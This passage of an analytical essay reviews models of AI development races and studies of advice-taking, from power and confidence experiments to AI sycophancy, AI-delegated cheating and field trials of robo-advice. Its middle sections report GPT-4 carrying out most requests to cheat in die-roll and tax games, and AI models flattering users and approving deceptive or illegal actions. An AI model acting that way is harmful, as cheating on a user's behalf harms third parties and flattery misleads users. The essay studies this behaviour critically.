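In the curse model, an actor who receives the aid can use it only to decide whether to act. In tactical use, the aid instead makes the action more likely to succeed. Suppose an actor is certain to attempt something harmful and succeeds 40% of the time. With an aid it would succeed 60% of the time. If failed attempts do no harm, then

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm if it succeeds

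Without the aid, the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance of success is 0.4. With the aid, the chance of success is 0.6, so expected harm falls only if the chance of an attempt drops below two-thirds. Among 100 such actors, the aid could persuade 30 to give up and still increase expected harm, because the remaining 70 would succeed 42 times, compared with 40 successes among all 100 without it. A survey that counted only changed decisions would show that 30% had followed the advice, but would miss the increase in harm.

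It also matters which attempts the actors give up. Suppose an actor has 15 harmful plans, six of which would succeed. If a forecasting tool identifies five of the doomed plans and the actor drops them, attempts fall by a third and the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the same six plans succeed and do the same harm. The general planning a coup would use a forecast this way, to avoid attempts that would fail.

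The two-thirds threshold assumes that failures are harmless, but a failed coup can kill many people. If a failure did half as much harm as a success, the aid would only have to bring the chance of an attempt below 87.5%. The threshold also leaves out other people's use of the tool. Police or auditors who have it may catch more attempts, which would bring the success rate back down. Unlike Drescher's argument, this arithmetic doesn't require the actor to have a larger set of methods than an honest person.

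### Whether better-informed racers take more risk

Blackwell's result also fails when several actors have information and respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

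A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others are doing. With n teams, the choice depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
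- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the winner has s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case, s stops at 1 if the formula gives a higher number. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) and maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
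|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety a lot because it has no other way to win. When teams also know one another's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster if it wins. But a leader that knows it is far ahead has no need to cut safety, so when enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own.

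In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two competing states and allows the one with the lower score to win. The odds of winning are e^(mk) to e^(mk′), where k and k′ are the two states' scores, m sets how decisive a lead is, and e is here the mathematical constant. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10.

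In the main simulation, enmity between states is high, and m measures how decisive a lead in capability is. When m is above about 6, the race is riskier if states know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. Below that, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, because closely matched states have less reason to cut corners when a small lead doesn't guarantee much. Learning one's own capability still never makes the race safer.

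Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force came to believe it was far behind. The United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. After Sputnik, accurate information sped up a race instead. The launch showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile case also fits imperfectly, because the Americans had been misled, whereas states in the model may lack information but are never systematically wrong.

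In both models, each actor chooses its safety level once, so the actors cannot enforce a deal by watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm may hold back because it expects its rival to respond to any increase in speed. When new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Better information about rivals therefore tends to help when actors can respond to what they see, and may hurt when they must commit in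 advance.

Most of these results concern knowledge of capabilities, but racers might instead use a decision aid to learn how dangerous the technology is. In all of these models, the racers already understand the danger correctly, so none of them directly shows what would happen if a forecast corrected someone who underestimated it. But actors in the models take more care when a disaster would be worse or more likely, which suggests that such a correction would make racers more careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that wrongly believed the risk was low might therefore race until a credible forecast changed their minds.

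Such a forecast might also help when only the more reckless racer believes it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disaster still reduces its own safety when its rival cares less. If the rival came to fear a disaster more, it would take more care, and the cautious state could then do the same.

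## Experiments on who listens to advice

In most of the models above, people who receive a forecast use it sensibly. Psychologists have tested this assumption since at least the 1990s, usually by asking participants to estimate some quantity, such as a university's annual tuition fee, showing them another person's estimate, and then asking for a final answer.

Suppose the true fee is $40,000. A participant first guesses $30,000, learns that an advisor guessed $46,000, and settles on $34,000. She has moved $4,000 of the $16,000 between her guess and the advisor's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. Averaging the two guesses would have given her $38,000, which is off by $2,000 instead of $6,000. The average does well here because one guess is too low and the other too high. If both had been too low, it would still have been no worse than picking one of them at random. Someone who can't tell which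 of two people is the better judge should therefore usually give the advice a weight of about 0.5, which researchers use as a benchmark.

Most people give advice much less weight than that. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gives one possible explanation, which is that people know the reasons for their own estimate better than they know the advisor's. If so, a forecasting tool that explains its answers should have more influence than one that gives only a number. But the paper also reports that ChatGPT's advice on moral questions swayed people whether or not it came with reasons.

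### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether powerful people discount advice more than others do. They might, because they depend less on others, and an earlier study suggested that managers who worry about losing power may resist decision aids. But other research had found that powerful people concentrate well on whatever serves their goals, which should include useful advice.

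In all four of their studies, more power went with less advice taking:

| Participants | Source of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 208 professionals about to start business school | Their own ratings of their power at work | Coworkers rated the more powerful as taking less advice (−0.12) |
| 63 undergraduates | Their own ratings of their power over other people | The more powerful gave advice less weight (−0.32) |
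| 254 adults online | Two minutes of writing about having or lacking power | Weight of 0.19 with power, 0.28 without, 0.26 in a neutral group |
| 126 undergraduates | Five minutes of writing about having or lacking power | Weight of 0.19 with power, 0.25 without |

The figures for the first two studies show how many standard deviations advice taking changed for each standard deviation of power, after adjusting for other differences between participants.

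The workplace survey is the most realistic of the four studies, but its result is fragile. The plain correlation between power and advice taking was −0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The relationship became significant only after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the participant, and whether they considered the participant a good leader. The last adjustment is reasonable, because people who like a colleague may rate that colleague highly on everything, but it makes the result depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

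The two experiments with writing tasks are more convincing because random assignment determined who felt powerful. In the online experiment, participants estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals, before seeing another person's estimates. Those who wrote about meals gave the advice about as much weight as those who wrote about lacking power. This suggests that feeling powerful makes people listen less, not that feeling powerless makes them listen more.

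The effect is modest. In an earlier example, someone put the risk of an accident at 20% and then heard a forecast of 70%. With the weights from the online experiment, a person who felt powerful would raise the estimate to 29.5% and one who felt powerless would raise it to 34%. If both would cancel the project at any risk above 32%, only the one who felt powerless would cancel. If the threshold were 50%, neither would cancel, because exceeding it takes a weight of more than 0.6 on the forecast. The advice in this experiment was correct to the nearest dollar, and both groups undervalued it by much more than they differed from each other.

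See and colleagues think that power reduces advice taking by making people more confident. In the online experiment, participants who had written about having power rated their confidence at 4.32 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for those who had written about lacking it, although the two groups' first estimates were about equally accurate. Adjusting for confidence shrank the link between power and advice taking by nearly half in three of the studies, but by only about an eighth in the online experiment. The researchers found no sign that mood or a failure to see other people's perspective explained the rest. Because they didn't manipulate confidence separately, some other effect of power that accompanies confidence could be responsible.

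Confidence matters more than power when comparing cautious and reckless actors, because overconfidence is one cause of recklessness. An overconfident chief executive is more likely to start a dangerous project and, if See and colleagues are right, less likely to change course after a warning. The extra confidence in these experiments was unfounded, but confident people tend to be somewhat more accurate than others, so ignoring advice is not always a mistake.

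The last experiment tested whether the powerful participants also gave less accurate answers. See and colleagues used real estimates from earlier participants as advice, so its quality varied. Participants who had written about having power missed the true tuition fees by $10,015 on average, and those who had written about lacking it missed by $8,748. The paper's abstract says the powerful were less accurate, but the difference is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). There is better evidence that they used the advice less well. The powerful group's average error was $1,542 larger than if they had always averaged their own estimate with the advisor's, and the powerless group's was $498 larger (p = 0.013).

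Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported four experiments with similar results. The research misconduct findings against Gino don't by themselves show that anything is wrong with this paper, but it should not count as further support unless its data have been independently checked.

### Power as a responsibility

How powerful people think about their power also affects how much advice they take. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, distinguished between people who see power mainly as a set of duties and people who see it mainly as a chance to do what they want. They asked supervisors how they saw their power, and asked their subordinates how readily the supervisors took advice. In one experiment, they had managers and other professionals think about their position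 in one of these two ways, then gave them advice from experts. In another, they assigned participants a powerful role, described it in terms of either responsibilities or opportunities, and had a less powerful teammate advise them.

In all three studies, people who saw power as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it as an opportunity. De Wit and colleagues had expected a sense of responsibility to make people less sure of themselves, but lower confidence did not explain the difference. The people who felt responsible valued advice more. An organisation that wants its leaders to listen therefore doesn't necessarily have to undermine their confidence.

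These studies come closer than See and colleagues' to comparing cautious actors with reckless ones. Someone who feels responsible for a project's outcome seems more likely to worry about an accident than someone who sees the project as a chance to become known. But responsibility in this sense means feeling obliged to do something, and that obligation may have nothing to do with preventing harm. A manager may feel responsible to shareholders for finishing on time. The general planning a coup may sincerely think it his duty to save the country, and if so, these results suggest that he would take more advice. De Wit and colleagues also point out that someone who sees power as an opportunity may use it for the common good.

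They add that powerful people often ask for advice, sometimes mainly for political purposes. A minister might commission a forecast to be seen consulting experts, with no intention of acting on it. Most advice experiments can't detect this because every participant receives advice without asking for it.

### From students to heads of government

Researchers can't randomly assign people to political office, so experiments on power briefly make participants feel powerful, for example by having them write for two minutes about a time they had power. These experiments can show that feeling powerful causes people to discount advice. The effect appeared in both undergraduates and a wider group of adults online, so it probably occurs in some political leaders too. But we can't assume it would be the same size in someone who has spent ten years in office.

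The effect could be larger in a real leader. If confident people are more likely to reach high office, leaders will tend to be confident before they gain any power, and power will then make them more so. See and colleagues suggest that people may also discount advice more once they have publicly committed to an answer, as politicians often have but the participants had not.

It could also be smaller. A head of government who misjudges a war may lose office, and so has more reason to listen than a participant who loses almost nothing by misjudging a tuition fee. The experiments also asked participants for an estimate before giving them advice, whereas leaders often get a briefing on an unfamiliar subject before they have formed a view. See and colleagues think that the powerful and the powerless might respond to advice in much the same way when the advice comes first.

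Leaders may get less candid advice than the participants in these experiments, whose advisors had nothing to fear from them. An official whose career depends on a minister may tone down bad news or withhold it. A minister who knows this might sensibly give the official's advice less weight, or assume the truth is worse than reported. An AI advisor has no career to protect, but the people who set it up and pass on its findings do, and they may also tone down or withhold bad news.

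Finally, participants in these experiments could accept the advice without having to abandon a plan, even if the tuition fee turned out to be higher than they had thought. A chief executive would find it much harder to accept a warning about a project on which they had staked their reputation. Studies of leaders' own decisions, including how governments have treated their intelligence agencies' reports, are better evidence about such warnings, although they lack the control of an experiment.

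### When the advisor is an AI system

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that people often rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but that under some conditions they prefer its advice. According to *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), people decide whether to accept AI advice partly based on their own confidence, which may be misplaced. Since power seems to raise confidence, powerful people might discount AI advice as they discount human advice, though this combines findings from separate studies rather than testing the idea directly. But a leader who resents correction from a subordinate might mind it less from a machine in private.

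Time pressure may affect reckless actors differently than confidence does. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a study in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. A company racing a competitor makes many decisions quickly, so competition might increase its use of AI advice. But if the company has already decided to race, much of that advice will be about how to win.

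The most direct evidence that people act on AI advice is the trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran it with GPT-4o. Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75% said they had followed the model's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who only talked about hobbies or interests. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points.

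The 75% figure is compatible with the much lower weights in the earlier experiments. Someone who decides to walk for ten minutes a day after a chatbot recommends an hour may truthfully say they followed its advice, though their weight of advice would be only about 0.17. The trial also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done, given two to three weeks after the conversation. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

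People did not become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. The researchers had an AI model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and more than 60% of participants said they followed even the advice with the highest ratings. Of those with very severe problems, 62% followed the advice. This could be dangerous if the advice were bad, but the researchers filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it.

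Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This finding may not extend to forecasts that contradict a user's expectations, because surprising advice can still be welcome. A person who wants to sleep better, for example, may be glad to hear a suggestion they had never considered. The participants had also come to discuss a problem they wanted to solve, unlike a manager who wants approval for a plan.

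### Advice that pays and advice that costs

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, come closer to testing unwelcome advice, because following some of the advice cost participants money. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reports were worth from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten was paid. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in a group lied.

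Before reporting, most participants read short advice encouraging them either to be honest or to lie. Some of it came from other people and some from GPT-J, an AI language model that Leib and colleagues had trained on the human advice. Among participants who did not know the source, the average report was 3.98 without advice, 4.00 after AI advice to be honest, and 4.59 after AI advice to lie. Advice to lie more than doubled the excess over the honest average of 3.5, from 0.48 to 1.09, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

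Human advice had about the same effect as AI advice, and participants could not tell the two apart. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI system did not change its effect. Participants who had read advice to lie rated reporting a higher number than they had rolled as easier to justify (41 out of 100) than did those who had read advice to be honest (28). People may have used the advice as an excuse to do what was already in their interest.

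This resembles tactical use, but participants learned nothing new from the advice to be honest, because they already knew that lying was wrong. A company may learn something new from a forecast that its project will probably end in an accident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people ignore appeals to conscience than that they ignore warnings.

Leib and colleagues also tested advice from people who would earn the same amount as the person they advised, and from an AI trained on what those people wrote. This advice raised reports too, although the increase was not statistically significant in one of the four versions (p = 0.066). An AI advisor might similarly encourage dishonesty if its developers train it only to serve its user's financial interests.

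An AI system can also do the lying itself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a similar task, in which participants earned between 1 and 6 cents for each of ten reported rolls. Some participants reported their own rolls and others had a machine report for them. Chance decided how each participant would instruct the machine:

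| How the participant reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The dial let participants profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. It was assigned at random, so the people who used it were presumably no less honest by nature than those who reported for themselves. This is a problem for any theory that sorts actors into responsible and irresponsible ones and then asks which group gains from AI, because the tool itself affected how many people behaved irresponsibly. A manager who tells an AI system to finish a project three months early, without asking how, is in a similar position to a participant who turned the dial towards profit.

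In another experiment, participants could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to use it when it let them cheat without telling it to, but about half used it whichever way they had to instruct it. This is one of the few results here about adoption, and it provides no evidence that a tool suited to dishonesty, such as the dial, attracts more users. However, the sums were tiny, and a company with millions at stake might choose its tools more carefully.

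Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. But according to a research summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while people carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In a similar tax evasion game, the figures were 61% and 26%.

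The human agents' refusals support Drescher's suggestion that people with bad aims may struggle to find staff. An AI agent that complies would remove that obstacle. This should matter less for cautious organisations, because they give fewer orders that a conscientious employee would refuse. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have replaced, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than the other safeguards did. But somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct to ban it, and a reckless organisation that runs its own model can leave the ban out.

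### Advisors that agree with the user

AI systems often show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, so users may not receive any unwelcome advice to ignore. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisors and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The models did this even when users described deceptive or illegal actions.

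The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, but increased their trust in the AI. Because users may prefer an AI that serves them worse, companies have a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in their products.

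The experiments concerned personal conflicts and what people said they were willing to do, so they can't show how a company would respond to flattery about a dangerous project. But a sycophantic advisor could affect cautious and reckless companies differently even if both trusted it equally. Agreeing with a company that wants to cancel a project because of the accident risk leaves a safe decision in place, while agreeing with one that wants to go ahead deprives outsiders of the protection an honest warning might have given them. The cautious company can also suffer if it cancels a good project because of a mistaken fear and the advisor doesn't say so.

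*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. A company that wants to go ahead with a project may therefore accept a badly argued forecast of success, even though it would look for flaws in a forecast of failure.

It is less clear that flattery makes people follow advice. In the AI Security Institute's trial, people were no more likely to follow advice from conversations that scored higher for overall sycophancy. When the researchers looked at particular kinds of sycophancy, people who received more flattery did follow the advice more often. But the researchers had not planned this comparison and did not control how much flattery each person received. People who invited flattery may have been more inclined to follow advice anyway.

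### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested nearly 300 managers and executives. They saw recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, and the other half could consult ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their prediction.

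The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their revised predictions were worse than their original ones. Those who talked with colleagues became more cautious, and their predictions improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers probably contributed to its users' overconfidence.

The model's errors may also have contributed. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue, and that their forecasts are too optimistic and too certain. An executive who had just looked at Nvidia's past prices could therefore have received a confident forecast that also relied too heavily on the recent trend.

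The study tested only Nvidia's shares, so the accuracy results depended heavily on how that one stock happened to perform. If the price had risen more than expected, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The change in confidence is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on the later price. The executives also used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and might have done better with one of the systems designed for forecasting that now rival the best human forecasters.

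ChatGPT made the executives more optimistic, so they didn't simply ignore its advice. This is consistent with See and colleagues' finding that feeling powerful reduces the weight people give to advice without bringing it to zero, but it suggests that the content of the advice matters too. An optimistic forecast is easy for executives to accept, especially if they already believe in the company. Researchers could test whether executives also accept bad news from an AI system by randomly giving some of them a pessimistic forecast and others an equally well-supported optimistic one, on a project that each executive wants to pursue.

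Comparing views with colleagues may matter as much as the advice from ChatGPT. A chief executive who consults an AI system alone can form a view before anyone can object. An organisation could reduce this risk by having its managers discuss the AI forecast before they decide, though Parra-Moyano and colleagues did not test that combination. Cautious organisations seem more likely to insist on such a discussion than companies racing competitors, which may skip it to save time.

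## Field trials in which advice was offered

Unlike most of these experiments, field trials can show who wants advice. Researchers offer it to people with real decisions to make, then record who accepts it, who follows it and who ends up better off. Such trials have involved private investors, small businesses, mayors and city departments.

### An offer that most investors declined

*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial run with one of the largest brokerages in Germany, which offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. The brokerage emailed them in 2009 and phoned those who didn't respond. A commercial computer program produced the advice, and the brokerage charged no commission during the trial, so it had no reason to push expensive products. The advice was sound by the standards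 of finance theory. For example, following it would have reduced German shares from 52% to 31% of the investors' portfolios.

Only about 5% of the customers accepted. *Good Financial Advice*, a 2011 summary by the same researchers, reports that those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier, more financially sophisticated and longer-standing customers. Customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept, although they had more to gain.

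Most of the customers who accepted the offer followed none of the recommendations. More than a third did the opposite, buying securities that were not recommended and selling ones they were advised to keep. About 400 people accepted and fewer than half of them followed any of the advice, so it influenced at most one in 40 of the customers who were offered it for free.

The few who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios, meaning less risk for the same expected return, and the least sophisticated investors improved most. Those who accepted the advice and then ignored it would have gained even more from following it than those who did. LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* summarises an early draft of the study and reports a return of 24.8% for those who carried out the advice, compared with 21.2% for the rest. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is weak evidence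 of a benefit, because these investors chose to follow the advice and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Better diversification is also meant to reduce risk, which a return over less than a year doesn't measure.

The researchers suggest that following the advice may have been too much trouble, since it meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio. But these investors already replaced 70% of their portfolios every year. The investors may also have seen no reason to trust this advice more than the worse advice available elsewhere. If so, some of those who declined were being careful, because a free offer from a company that earns money when its customers trade can look like a sales pitch.

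### Advice that one click carries out

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a program that an Indian brokerage gave its clients in July 2015. The program used three years of share prices to work out which mix of shares offered the best expected return for its risk. It then listed the trades needed to reach that mix, and the client could make all of them with one click.

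Clients who used the program were about the same age as those who didn't, and the same proportion were men. But they had more money invested and paid more attention to it. During the study they logged in 658 times on average, compared with 433 for non-users, and made 186 trades, compared with 122. The shares they bought also did slightly better, trailing the market by 0.86% on average over the following month, compared with 1.22% for shares bought by non-users. These figures cover the months before and after people started using the program, so the program itself may explain part of the difference.

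The clients who gained most had held only one or two different shares before using the program. On average they roughly doubled that number afterwards, although only about 38% of them increased it at all. Their portfolios also became much less volatile on average. The typical client used the program just once.

Clients who already held more than ten shares gained much less. Their portfolios became a little less volatile, but with a tool that made trading easier, they traded more and paid more in fees without earning better returns on average.

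However many shares they had held, clients became less prone to three common mistakes: selling shares that had risen while keeping ones that had fallen, buying whatever had recently gone up, and trading mainly the best and worst performers in their portfolios. Some of this improvement may be mechanical, since a client who accepts a list of sensible trades will make fewer bad ones that day without having learned anything. This matters little here, because a tool can protect outsiders from a reckless manager's mistakes without making the manager any wiser, as long as the manager keeps accepting its advice.

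D'Acunto and colleagues mostly compared the same clients before and after they used the program, rather than randomly assigning clients to use it. They also compared clients who answered a promotional call from the brokerage's advisers and tried the program during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The results were similar, but the second comparison is imperfect because everyone in the first group had agreed to try the program, while the second group must have included some people who would have said no.

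### An AI advisor for small businesses in Kenya

In both brokerages the advice came from a formula and was mostly good. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found that advice from a chatbot varies more. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs ran businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet shops, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half of them could ask a GPT-4-based advisor questions over WhatsApp. The others received links to standard business guides, which earlier research suggested few of them would read.

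The advisor answered each question with three to five suggestions, and users could ask for more detail on any of them. The researchers warned users that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt.

On average, access to the advisor had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that had been doing better or worse than the median before the trial, and the two groups fared very differently. The figures on use and on business changes come from the paper's online appendix:

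| | Weak performers | Strong performers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the advisor at least one question | 90% | 86% |
| Median number of messages from those who asked | 9 | 8 |
| Effect on the share who reported discounts or advertising | +12 points | −5 points (may be chance) |
| Effect on the share who mentioned the AI when describing changes | +2 points (may be chance) | +10 points |
| Effect on revenue and profits | About −10% | About +15% |

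The loss among weak performers is better established than the gain among strong ones, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The difference between the two groups is significant. Frequent prior use of ChatGPT made no clear difference.

In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they report that weak and strong performers differed in which advice they chose to carry out, and that neither the questions they asked nor the advice they received seems to account for the gap. Weak performers tended to adopt generic suggestions such as cutting prices, which can easily lose money. Strong performers more often found something that suited their business. One added a small salon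 to an internet shop and used solar power when the electricity failed.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, attributes this to judgement, arguing that strong performers were better at choosing among the advisor's suggestions. This is plausible, but the trial sorted owners by their past revenue and profits, which depend on more than judgement. An owner with little cash can cut prices immediately but may be unable to buy solar panels, even if they are a good idea. A trial that gave some of the weak performers money as well as advice could separate the two explanations.

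The weak performers who cut their prices took advice well by the usual measure, since they acted on it, but they lost money. Blackwell's result that free information can't hurt doesn't apply to these owners, because they apparently didn't know how reliable the advice was. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer poor suggestions. But even a good model will give generic advice to an owner who tells it little about the business.

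The trial measured only the benefit to the businesses that took part, not the effects on their competitors or customers. A barber who gains customers by opening a salon may take them from a nearby salon, and a shop that cuts its prices too far loses money while its customers pay less.

### Mayors who were offered research

Heads of government are closer than shopkeepers to the actors whose recklessness would matter most. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors in Brazil are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy.

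The first experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The 764 participants, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn what a study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and more for studies with larger samples. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

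Hjort and colleagues also tested whether officials accepted good news about the programme more readily than bad news, and found little evidence that they did. This is one of the few tests of how people in power respond to disappointing findings. The result is encouraging, but it is statistically imprecise, and the officials had no particular reason to be attached to the programme.

In the second experiment, the researchers invited a random selection of mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters cost very little, and several studies had found that they work. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came, a high rate given that they could have been networking with other politicians. Younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend.

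Municipal officials reported 15 to 24 months later whether they were using the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% among municipalities whose mayors were not invited. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the invitations presumably raised the rate by only about 4 points among all invited municipalities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

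Mayors who could not run again were as likely to attend the session and adopt the letters as mayors who could. Facing an election is a form of competitive pressure, so this is slight evidence that such pressure doesn't make leaders listen less. But the letters bring in money and lose a mayor little political support, so a mayor under pressure has no reason to reject them.

### Cities that ignored their own results

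Unlike the mayors, who heard about research done elsewhere, the American cities in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) did their own, with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and other messages to residents, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. The new versions raised the response rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from 15%.

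It is hard to imagine easier advice to follow. The evidence was local, the change was cheap, and the department concerned had helped to design it and had already cleared it politically. DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department a few years later and found that the cities had adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials. The rate depended very little on what the trial had shown:

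| Circumstances of the trial | New version adopted |
|---|---|
| It did worse than the old approach | 25% |
| It did better, but the difference may have been chance | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| That employee was still there | 33% |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| The city already sent this kind of message | 67% |

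A department that already sent a letter every month could simply replace the old wording with the new. If it had created the letter for the trial, someone had to decide to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. The researchers and behavioural scientists surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues predicted a gap in adoption of 11 percentage points between the two cases, but the actual gap was 55 points. It was about as large among trials within the same city, so it doesn't simply reflect the difference between well-run and badly run cities.

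As a result, the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every version that worked. When the researchers asked what would have helped, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. This fits Forethought's point that a useful tool may go unused unless somebody in the organisation takes responsibility for it. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the research session had more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

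None of this looks like recklessness. City officials who find a better letter and forget to send it aren't pursuing a dangerous aim or rejecting unwelcome news. More likely, nobody had the job of using the study, though a historian who knew only that officials had commissioned it and then disregarded it might call them reckless.

### Need, skill, habit and caution

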